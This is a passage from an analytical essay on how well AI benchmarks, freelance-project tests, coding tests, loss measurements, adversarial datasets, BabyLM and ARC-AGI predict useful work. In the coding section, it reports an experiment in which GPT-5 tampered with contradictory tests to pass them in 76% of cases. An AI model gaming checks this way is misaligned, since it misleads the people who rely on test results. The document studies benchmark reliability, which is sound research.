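The answer keys also contained errors. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a "perfectly acceptable substitute to shampoo", but the answer key says that washing your hair with it is bad. In MultiRC, a reading test, "Mass of the object" is marked correct and "The object's mass" is marked wrong. Careful readers lose points on such items, while a fine-tuned system may have learned to answer as the people who wrote the key did. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that systems were superhuman at these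 tasks or that people were still better.

They also reported that ChatGPT scored far below the best fine-tuned systems. With no examples in its prompt, it scored 58.0% on COPA, where guessing gives 50%. GPT-3 had scored 92.0% on the same task in 2020 with 32 examples, so the format of the question probably explains much of the difference. Still, someone choosing an assistant by its SuperGLUE score in 2023 would have passed over ChatGPT for a system that could do little besides the benchmark's tasks.

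### Saturation

A benchmark reaches saturation when its scores no longer distinguish the best models and those scores are close to the highest achievable. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, built an index of saturation and applied it to 60 text benchmarks. It compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the amount of random error in their scores:

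R = (s₁ − s₅) / √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores and n is the number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth scores 90%. Then R is about 0.49 and the index is 0.78. If the fifth model scores only 80%, R is about 2.5 and the index falls to 0.002. Akhtar and colleagues call an index from 0.7 to 0.9 high and anything above 0.9 very high. Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high on 14 of those.

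The count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Statisticians would normally divide by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divided by its square root so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate the results. This makes the scores look much noisier than they are. With the usual formula, a two-point lead on 10,000 questions is about five times the random error, and the index would be almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the overall ranking changed little. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for estimating what share of them has worn out.

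The index also doesn't measure whether scores are near the highest achievable score, because nobody knows what that is for most benchmarks. So a test that every model fails can also get a high index value. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a technical advance can make such a test informative again.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though the trend could be due to chance. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, but this result is partly built into the formula, because more questions mean less random error.

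When the best models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, they may have mastered the task. But if the answer key is bad or the questions are unlike real work, customers learn little from a high score and can't use it to choose between those models.

### Paid freelance projects

A more direct approach is to give models work that someone has already paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and three people then compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

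The researchers first tried grading with detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Other agents delivered corrupted files, drawings made of basic shapes, and videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By Akhtar and colleagues' formula, the Remote Labor Index would then have had a saturation of about 0.94, a clear case of stagnation. Models were already close to human level on GDPval, the benchmark of shorter professional tasks, so doing well there did not predict success on whole projects.

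The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by mid-2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model.

Some of the early rise may have come from better working conditions. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticize its work. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A customer can buy the same setup, so the gain is real even if some of it didn't come from the model.

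Training toward the test is less of a worry here than on most benchmarks because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private, so developers can't easily train on the answers. They could train on similar freelance projects, but that would also be practice for paid work. But the index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with clients or colleagues, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can do those jobs.

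The results were also better than Finnveden had expected from prompting. In 2020, Finnveden doubted that anyone would automate a job by giving even an extremely powerful language model a description and ten examples. Fable 5.2 completed two-fifths of these projects from a brief and some files. A project is smaller than a job, but most of these would have taken a professional at least a day.

People still have to do the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it to match human decisions about older models, but the judge then gave newer models far too much credit.

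| | Success rate according to people | According to the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older models (combined) | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and AI judges often can't operate the software well enough. The AI judge still ranked the language models in nearly the right order, so automatic grading can show which one is better even when it overrates them all.

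### Open problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is the clearest case of a benchmark gain that came with useful results. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the benchmark's hardest level and says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

An open problem has no answer key, so a model can't have memorized the solution. A proof is also easier to judge than a video or a floor plan. Mathematicians can check it line by line, and a computer can do the same if the proof is in a suitable formal language. By late 2026, AI had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems. These results are valuable regardless of how the models score on benchmarks.

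Higher scores don't show that models are equally good at everything else. Ethan Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it was "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He found that it often worked at an expert's level but fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

### Code that passes the tests

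SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI has abandoned, gives an agent a real problem from a public software project and runs automatic tests on its solution. In the actual project, a maintainer has to read the code and decide whether to merge it into the shared program. METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would accept code that had passed the automatic tests.

Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 solutions by five models released in 2024 and 2025. They weren't told whether a person or an AI had written the code. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions and approved only 68% of them, though the projects had accepted all of them years earlier. To adjust for this inconsistency in review, METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%.

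Maintainers in the study would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke different parts of the program or didn't fix the problem at all. On average, the share of problems for which maintainers would merge a model's code was 35 points lower than the share that passed the tests. The gap was 24 points after an adjustment that divides the merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model passes the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would merge its code on 25%, the adjusted merge rate is about 37% and the gap is 23 points.

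The rate at which maintainers approved the models' work also seemed to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. This result is weak because the difference largely disappeared when METR kept only the models that were the best when released.

METR didn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after comments from the maintainer. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

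OpenAI found that some automatic tests also reject correct solutions because they were written to check one particular change. This was rare in METR's sample, where only one of 27 problems had code that maintainers approved even though it failed the tests.

Agents can also pass tests by cheating. Reiter's *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes an experiment with contradictory tests, such as one requiring the same calculation to give both 4 and 5. An agent can pass only by tampering with the test, and GPT-5 did so in 76% of cases. Reiter would rather measure how AI affects the people who use it. METR did this in early 2025 and found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers. The best models could then pass 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

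Newer coding benchmarks are meant to apply the maintainers' standard directly. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a company blog post, describes one that Cognition released in June 2026, whose criteria senior maintainers wrote. The best model scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest part. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1% on version 2.0, though scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

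### Epoch AI's own work

In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave an AI the tasks in Ho's job, and it failed all of them. Epoch AI then assembled 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged six models by the standards it applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the grading criteria. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

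Epoch AI repeated the test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that no model met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead that index and still fall short of what an employer needs. But the test had only eleven tasks, all from one research organization, and a model that does two-thirds of what a task requires could save an employee a lot of time.

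### Which scores predicted useful work

Anthropic published scores for four recent models on the Remote Labor Index and several other benchmarks, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 | 17.9 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1 | 45.5 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| AutomationBench (business procedures) | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 | 31.4 |
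| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3 | 87.2 | 79.5 | 83.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 |

*Scores in percent.*

Fable 5.2 scored highest on all five benchmarks, and Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 on each. The four models rank in the same order on the programming and business tests as on the freelance projects. GPT-6 Astra came last on the exam and the computer-use test, though it did better than Fable 5.1 on the projects. Four models are too few to prove much, but the pattern fits the other evidence that tests resembling paid work predict performance on it better than exams do.

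Fable 5.2 completed almost twice as many freelance projects as Opus 5.5, and none of the other tests predicted so large a lead. It beat Opus 5.5 by two points on OSWorld and by less than four on FrontierCode. This fits janus's point that a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. So benchmarks made of short tasks can understate progress as well as exaggerate it.

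SuperGLUE was a poor guide to useful work once fine-tuned systems reached the human score. SWE-bench Verified was better, since maintainers accepted more code from later models, but its scores, taken literally, overstated the amount of usable code by about a factor of two. So the direction of change in benchmark scores has been more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Slow adoption by businesses

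Hong and colleagues observed that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. They partly blamed the benchmarks, because developers sometimes train models to do well on them and benchmark makers prefer tasks that are easy to grade. If flawed benchmarks were the whole explanation, slow adoption would be evidence that models are less capable than they look.

However, businesses can have other reasons to be slow in adopting a capable model. In the exchange with Finnveden, the researcher from the GLUE group noted that workers often have to explain their decisions and take responsibility for them, and that other software may stop working if a model makes occasional mistakes. Finnveden thought that an error rate of 0.1% to 1% would be acceptable for many tasks, and that people had automated plenty of work with machines that couldn't be held responsible.

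The freelance projects show how much a company might gain from an imperfect model. Suppose it gives 100 projects to Fable 5.2 and 41 come back good enough to use. Mazeika and colleagues' evaluators needed about 11 minutes to judge each piece of work, so checking all 100 would take about 19 hours. A professional would have needed almost 1,200 hours to do the 41 good ones, if they are of average length. A real client would need longer to check the work, having no professional's version to compare it with, and would have to pay for the failed attempts. But the possible saving is so large that if a company doesn't use the model this way, that is weak evidence that the model can't do the work. The best success rate on these projects also rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months, and many companies take longer than that to change how they buy and check work.

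## Judging a model by how well it predicts text

Freelance projects resemble the work customers pay for, but people have to grade every one. Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, needs no tasks, answer key or graders. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers use loss to compare their models, and published its own figures going back to GPT-3.5.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

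Researchers report this measurement in several units. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 5% after "I", then gives "like" 40% and "chocolate" 10%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 0.92 and 2.30. Their average, 2.07, is the cross-entropy loss in units called nats.

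Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices:

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 2.0 nats per token is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 7.4 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's figures are for log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss.

Both numbers depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. A long token is usually harder to predict than a short one, so a model with longer tokens can have a higher loss per token even if it predicts the whole text better. Bits per byte avoids this problem by spreading the loss over the bytes of the original text, which are the same for every model:

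bits per byte = loss per token / (0.693 × bytes per token)

Dividing by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, converts nats to bits. At four bytes per token, a loss of 2.0 nats per token is about 0.72 bits per byte. The table compares two invented models on the same 1,000-byte text.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 250 | 200 |
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 7.4 | 11.0 |
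| Loss on the whole text, in nats | 500 | 480 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Model A has the better perplexity, but Model B is the better predictor.

Bits per byte also shows how far a model could compress a text. A compression program can use the model's predictions to give likely tokens short codes and unlikely ones long codes. A token with a probability of one in eight, for example, takes three bits. A byte is eight bits, so a model that needs only 0.72 bits per byte could shrink the text to about 9% of its original size, not counting the space the model itself takes up.

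### The attraction of loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, based the case for loss on this link with compression. He argued that most methods used in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to compress a huge body of text. To compress text well, a model has to find the patterns in it. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that the GPT-4.5 team held a similar view and preferred loss to task benchmarks as its main measure.

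Loss also avoids several problems with benchmark scores. Each token in the test text provides a graded prediction, so a text of a million tokens provides a million, while SuperGLUE's CB task had 57 development items. The text covers whatever its writers wrote about, not just the skills a benchmark maker chose. No prompt is needed to explain the task, because the model is tested on exactly what it was trained to do. By nostalgebraist's standard, loss is therefore an ecological evaluation of a base model, though only of its skill at prediction.

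In 2020, GPT-3's loss fell smoothly as compute grew, but nostalgebraist found many of its task scores flat or too noisy to interpret. A flat score could mean that better prediction wasn't giving the model the ability being tested or that the test detected it poorly, and both were partly true of WiC.

### OpenAI's loss record

Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of their training data. The results are surprising given the models' benchmark scores. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a lower loss than both, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched it. The loss began to improve steadily with GPT-5.3.

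METR, the evaluation group, measured the change in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) by fitting two joined straight lines to the figures, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. On the first line, which starts in 2022, loss falls by 0.022 a year. On the second, which starts in February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year, about seven times faster. The yearly improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. At the new rate, OpenAI's models would improve as much in about half a year as they had from GPT-3.5 to the start of 2026.

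The change is large, but the factor of seven is imprecise. The second line is fitted to only a few models spanning less than a year. The first line's slope is also so close to zero that small errors in it change the ratio a lot. If loss had fallen by 0.030 a year before 2026 instead of 0.022, the later rate would be only about five times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

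The test may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, they are harder to predict, so an uncorrected graph would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the speed-up that followed. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artifact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample of code was small.

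### A lasting speed-up or a backlog

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized METR for leaving out an ordinary explanation. According to gw, it was well known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its general training for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could have fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and used computing power that it already had. On this account, the steep line shows a company catching up, and progress should slow once the backlog is gone.

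Anthropic's figures fit this explanation only partly. Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thought this was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. A backlog at OpenAI can explain why its curve bends more sharply, but not why Anthropic's also bends. The two companies used different test texts, so we can't tell from these curves whose model predicts text better.

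Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's figures plotted against training compute instead of time. Without that graph, readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from more hardware. OpenAI's loss record doesn't account for compute, and neither did the SuperGLUE leaderboard.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Loss is an incomplete measure of ability. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, although judging by loss alone, the two would be about equally capable. Even the earlier GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 on the capability scale of Ho and colleagues.

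Most of the difference comes from what developers do after the general training. The loss figures are for base models, which have not yet been trained with reinforcement learning to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after general training. But Techkoll reports that Kaplan also wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index while hardly changing their loss.

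The timing supports this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started building reasoning models. OpenAI's loss was almost flat at the time. It began to fall quickly in 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a matching change.

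Three METR researchers suggested an explanation in a short note, which Techkoll summarizes. Models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example when they reason at length before answering. A developer can improve this skill, and so raise the model's benchmark scores, while the base model's loss barely changes. This is plausible because in the loss test the model predicts one token at a time and is always given the correct text up to that point, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In a long task, it has to build on its own earlier output.

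Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much models with equal loss can differ. The study covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the loss of each one's base model for differences in tokens, then fitted a formula of this form:

index score = constant − b × loss of the base model + 6.9 × years since the first release

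The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If two models are built on equally good base models but one came out a year later, the formula predicts that the later model will score 6.9 points higher (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), about a third of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over roughly the same period, so about 52% of that rate did not depend on better text prediction.

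The formula uses release date as well as loss, so the 90% doesn't show how well loss alone tracks the index. Later models also tend to have lower loss, so the two effects are hard to separate with only 19 models. The 6.9 points include any gains from benchmark-targeted training. If developers got better at preparing models for the tests in the index, scores at the same loss would rise even if the models became no more useful. Real improvements from reinforcement learning could also raise scores at the same loss, and the formula doesn't separate the two causes.

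Loss is more useful for comparing models trained in similar ways. It predicted overall benchmark scores fairly well in Epoch AI's 2023 test, before reasoning models existed.

### What a fall in loss means

Brown and colleagues worried in 2020 that a lower loss might only reflect trivial details of the text. For example, suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step in a piece of reasoning, and a model raises its probability of getting that step right from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by 0.0045. Now suppose half of all tokens are punctuation, spacing and other easy items, and a second model raises its probability on these from 95% to 96%. Its average loss falls by 0.0052. The second model has improved more by this measure, although it has learned almost nothing that a user would notice.

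A small fall in loss can also have large effects. In janus's example of a 100-token answer, a model whose accuracy on each token rises from 99% to 99.9% goes from usually failing to usually succeeding. If those percentages are the probabilities it gives to the right tokens, its loss falls by only 0.009. Weights & Biases likewise says in its account of GPT-4.5 that small improvements in loss can change a model's behavior disproportionately.

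A developer who knows the next model's loss still doesn't know what the model will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Benchmarks have many faults, but a coding benchmark at least gives some evidence of how well a model codes.

The result also depends on the choice of text. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected to the usual practice of reporting one perplexity for a large mixed collection. They built a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts each of 546 kinds of text. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.5 on code and 2.5 on fiction, and another has the reverse. On a collection that is 80% code, the first model has the lower average loss, 1.7 against 2.3. On one that is 80% fiction, the second model leads by the same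 margin. A developer that chooses the collection can therefore determine which model scores better, much as developers now choose which benchmarks to feature in their announcements.

OpenAI's use of code is open to this objection, since developers have emphasized code more in recent training. If they simply added more of it, loss on code would fall faster than loss on other text. Ivanov checked whether this mattered for open-weight models by measuring their loss on three collections: web text, code and a miscellaneous mix. The three losses correlated strongly, and the main finding hardly changed with the choice of collection. This weakens the objection but doesn't settle it for OpenAI's models, because losses on individual datasets didn't always correlate as strongly and OpenAI's sample comes from a single company's code.

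### Tuning toward a known text

Developers can chase a lower loss as easily as a higher benchmark score. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set loss on a known dataset as quickly as possible. Contestants kept dozens of changes that shortened the time, many by less than 5%. Then Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, reported cutting the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, a bigger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined.

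Brunborg did this by giving the model hints based on n-grams, short runs of tokens. When the same few tokens have appeared before, whatever followed them is a good clue to what comes next. This is a clever and legitimate way to win the contest, and it may make training cheaper. But looking up familiar phrases may not help a model solve problems that require reasoning, so the sixfold gain in speed is poor evidence of a similar gain in general capability.

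Contamination is a danger too, because a model that has memorized the test text will predict it almost perfectly. Ivanov avoided this by using only text written after the models' training data ended. Fresh text is much easier to find than the fresh exam questions most benchmarks would need. But outsiders can run this test only if they have the base model, so for the leading closed models they have to rely on the developer's figures.

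Pachocki wanted to use loss to limit AI development as well as to compare models. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each one until they were better able to understand and monitor their models. According to Ivanov's figures, a limit on loss alone would at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open-weight models also hold for the leading closed ones.

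Such a limit would also reverse the incentive, since developers would want their loss to look high. Ivanov notes that a model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do appear. A developer could raise the loss more subtly by multiplying all of a model's probabilities by 0.9 and assigning the remaining 10% to a meaningless token. The loss would rise by 0.105 on every token, which is about eight months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 rate. If the developer then blocked the meaningless token, the model would write exactly as it did before.

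## Tests built to be harder to game

Loss doesn't show which tasks a model can do, and developers can tune toward it too. Other researchers have kept task scores but changed what a model must do to score well, for example by rewriting questions so that shortcuts no longer work or by limiting its training text.

### Small edits that change the answer

A fine-tuned model can score well by learning a dataset's quirks, for example by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) proposed that people who know a dataset well make small edits to some of its test items, usually so that the right answer changes. An item and its edited versions form a contrast set. For example, the film review "The opening drags, but I loved the rest" might become "I loved the opening, but the rest drags". Both versions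 use the same words, so a model that only counts favorable words will get one of them wrong.

Gardner and colleagues edited items from ten datasets, and models scored up to about 25 points lower on the edited versions. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from about 94% to 84%. Recent models also score lower on MaxxBench's altered coding tasks, so small edits may still reduce scores in 2026.

A developer could raise its score on contrast sets by generating thousands of edited pairs and training on them. The model might learn to read more carefully, or it might just learn the kinds of edits experts tend to make. The experts also can't remove a shortcut they haven't thought of.

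### Questions chosen because a model failed

In adversarial collection, unlike in contrast sets, writers look at a model's answers and try to write questions it will answer incorrectly. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this method to build the ANLI benchmark, described in *Adversarial NLI*. They gave each writer a passage and asked for a statement that the passage supported, contradicted or left open. The statement could go into the test set if the model misclassified it and other people agreed with the writer. For example, if a passage said that a bridge closed in 1988 and reopened four years later, the writer could write "Cars could cross the bridge in 1990". To classify this correctly as false, a model has to work out that the bridge was closed until 1992.

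Nie and colleagues collected test items in three rounds, the first against BERT-Large and the others against stronger models based on RoBERTa. Even after training on items from all three rounds, RoBERTa scored only about 74%, 49% and 44% on them, compared with 33% for guessing. With examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about 40% on the third round in 2020, and Google's PaLM passed 50% two years later.

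Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the method into a public website, which they described in *Dynabench*. Visitors tried to fool a current model at tasks such as answering questions or recognizing hate speech. Developers could then train a better model on the successful attempts and put it on the site for the next round. On most tasks, people fooled the models in about a third of their attempts.

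The test is adversarial only for the model that the writers are trying to fool. Suppose they write 1,000 questions and Model X gets 900 right. The 100 questions it missed become the test, so Model X scores zero. Model Y, released a year later, would also get 900 of the original questions right, but its mistakes are unrelated to Model X's. It will score about 90% on the test, although the two models are equally good. If Model Y shares half of Model X's mistakes, perhaps because both learned from similar text, it will score 50%.

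ANLI therefore tested GPT-3 on a fixed set of questions that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa, rather than on questions written to find GPT-3's own weaknesses. A high score on old adversarial questions doesn't show that a model is hard to fool, and a low score may partly reflect its similarity to the models the question writers targeted. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, also warned that such collections can leave out important abilities because current models already have them.

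Fixed adversarial test sets are easy to train toward. ANLI, for example, came with more than 160,000 training items, and a developer can generate more in the same style. A new round of items written to fool the latest model would expose a narrow improvement, but people have to write those items, and scores from different rounds aren't comparable.

### Learning from a limited amount of text

In 2020, Linzen proposed a "generalization leaderboard" on which all models would train on the same moderately sized collection of text, with separate rankings for models trained on smaller and smaller portions of it. One ranking could use transcripts of adults talking to children. Developers would train and test a model separately in each language, since a design that learns English quickly may struggle with other languages.

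Linzen would also ban fine-tuning on the test's own examples and have experts write items that show how a competent reader should answer. Unlike ANLI's writers, these experts would not try to fool a particular model. The leaderboard would break down every score by type of sentence, and could reward a large gain on one type even if scores on other types fell slightly.

One objection is that children also see and touch things, so it is unfair to compare only the words they hear with a model's training text. Linzen doubted that any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the much larger amount of text a model like T5 learns from. Researchers could test this by adding images and other information to the leaderboard's training data and measuring how much they help.

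The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, puts much of this into practice, and Linzen is now one of its organizers. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), the call for papers for the 2026 contest, describes two standard tracks, one for models trained on fewer than 100 million words and the other for models trained on fewer than 10 million. A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese.

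Many of the contest's tests don't require the model to write anything. BLiMP, for example, pairs a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one, such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". The model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) introduces SubSegDeBERTa, a model trained under the 100-million-word limit. It learns how to split words into tokens during training instead of following a fixed scheme. The table compares it with the organizers' GPT-2 baseline, which was trained on the same text.

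| | Guessing | GPT-2 baseline | SubSegDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP (grammar) | 50.0 | 74.7 | 78.2 |
| BLiMP supplement | 50.0 | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| EWoK (basic knowledge of the world) | 50.0 | 54.4 | 55.4 |
| Entity tracking (what is where after several changes) | 20.0 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| COMPS (properties of things) | 50.0 | 55.9 | 57.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 37.5 | 36.6 | 40.0 |
| **Average** | **42.9** | **50.6** | **53.7** |

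An ordinary DeBERTa model with matching settings averaged 49.4, so learning to split words seems to have added about four points. However, both models in the table learned much more about grammar than about anything else. The GPT-2 baseline did worse than guessing on entity tracking. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) treats entity tracking and EWoK as supplementary tests because their results seem noisier, so small leads on them mean little.

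Recent winners have succeeded with new training methods. The 2025 winner of the 10-million-word track for language tasks changed which words it hid from the model as training went on. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (Song, Qian and colleagues, July 2026) reports on a contest limited to 102 million Chinese words. The winning team also trained its model to predict pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters. Such ideas could go unnoticed in a contest where everyone can add more text, but success with so little text doesn't show that they would help a model trained on trillions of words.

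BabyLM entrants can still raise their scores by spending more on compute. The rules limit the number of training words and allow at most ten passes through them, but they don't limit compute. The organizers' report on the 2024 contest found a strong relationship between training compute and average score. Entrants can also design their models for the known tests. According to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), they compete to do well on specific grammar benchmarks.

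### Puzzles and games that are new to the model

The ARC-AGI tests try to make practice useless by giving every solver unfamiliar problems, whereas BabyLM limits practice by restricting the amount of training text. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 and defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 100,000, an ordinary benchmark would give them the same score even though the first learned far more efficiently.

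A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. For example, the first grid might show a blue outline and the second the same outline filled with yellow. The solver then has to fill in a new outline. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format, but its puzzles combine more rules and typically take people about 300 seconds instead of 30.

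ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of colored squares, can press a few keys or click on a square, and has to discover both the rules and the goal. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures efficiency by counting moves on each level:

level score = (moves by a typical successful person / moves by the model)²

If the person needs 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more, and a cap limits the reward for beating people. *ARC Prize 2025* expressed hope that this would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI learn. But only moves count, so a model can do any amount of calculation between them without losing points.

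The table shows how quickly scores have risen, using figures from the launch paper, ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| | Early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20%, 2020 contest winner | 98.5%, several models |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24%, 2025 contest winner | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.2%, Claude Fable 5.2; 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra with a different setup |

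*The contests used different hidden puzzles from the tests of commercial models, so the comparison is rough.*

Making models larger was not enough to solve even the first version. The launch paper reports that base models still did poorly on it in March 2026, and attributes the rise in scores to models that reason at length before answering. This limits what GPT-3's defenders could claim for scale alone.

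Low scores were also easy to misread. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, noted that language models scored above 90% on many MMLU subjects but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2, and concluded that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems were "orthogonal", or unrelated. The gap doesn't show this, since ARC-AGI-2 may just have been harder, and by November the best models scored above 90% on it too.

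### One model with two scores

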